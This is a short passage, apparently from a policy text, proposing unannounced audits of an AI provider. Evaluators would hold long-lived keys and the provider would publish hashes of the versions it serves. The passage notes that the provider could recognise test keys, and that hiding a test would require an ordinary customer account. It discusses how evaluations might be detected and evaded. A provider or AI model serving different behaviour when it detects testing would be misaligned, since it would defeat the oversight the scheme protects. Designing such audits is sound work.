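An AI provider could do something similar. The evaluators' keys could stay valid for 90 days, and the evaluators could use them on any ten of those days without notice. Each day, the provider would report a hash of the version it was serving, and it would keep each old version available for three days after replacing it, so the evaluators could test what it had reported. The provider would have no time to prepare, but it would know that a test was under way because its gateway would recognise the keys. To hide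 the test from the provider, the Commission would have to use an ordinary customer's account and accept the logging that comes with it.
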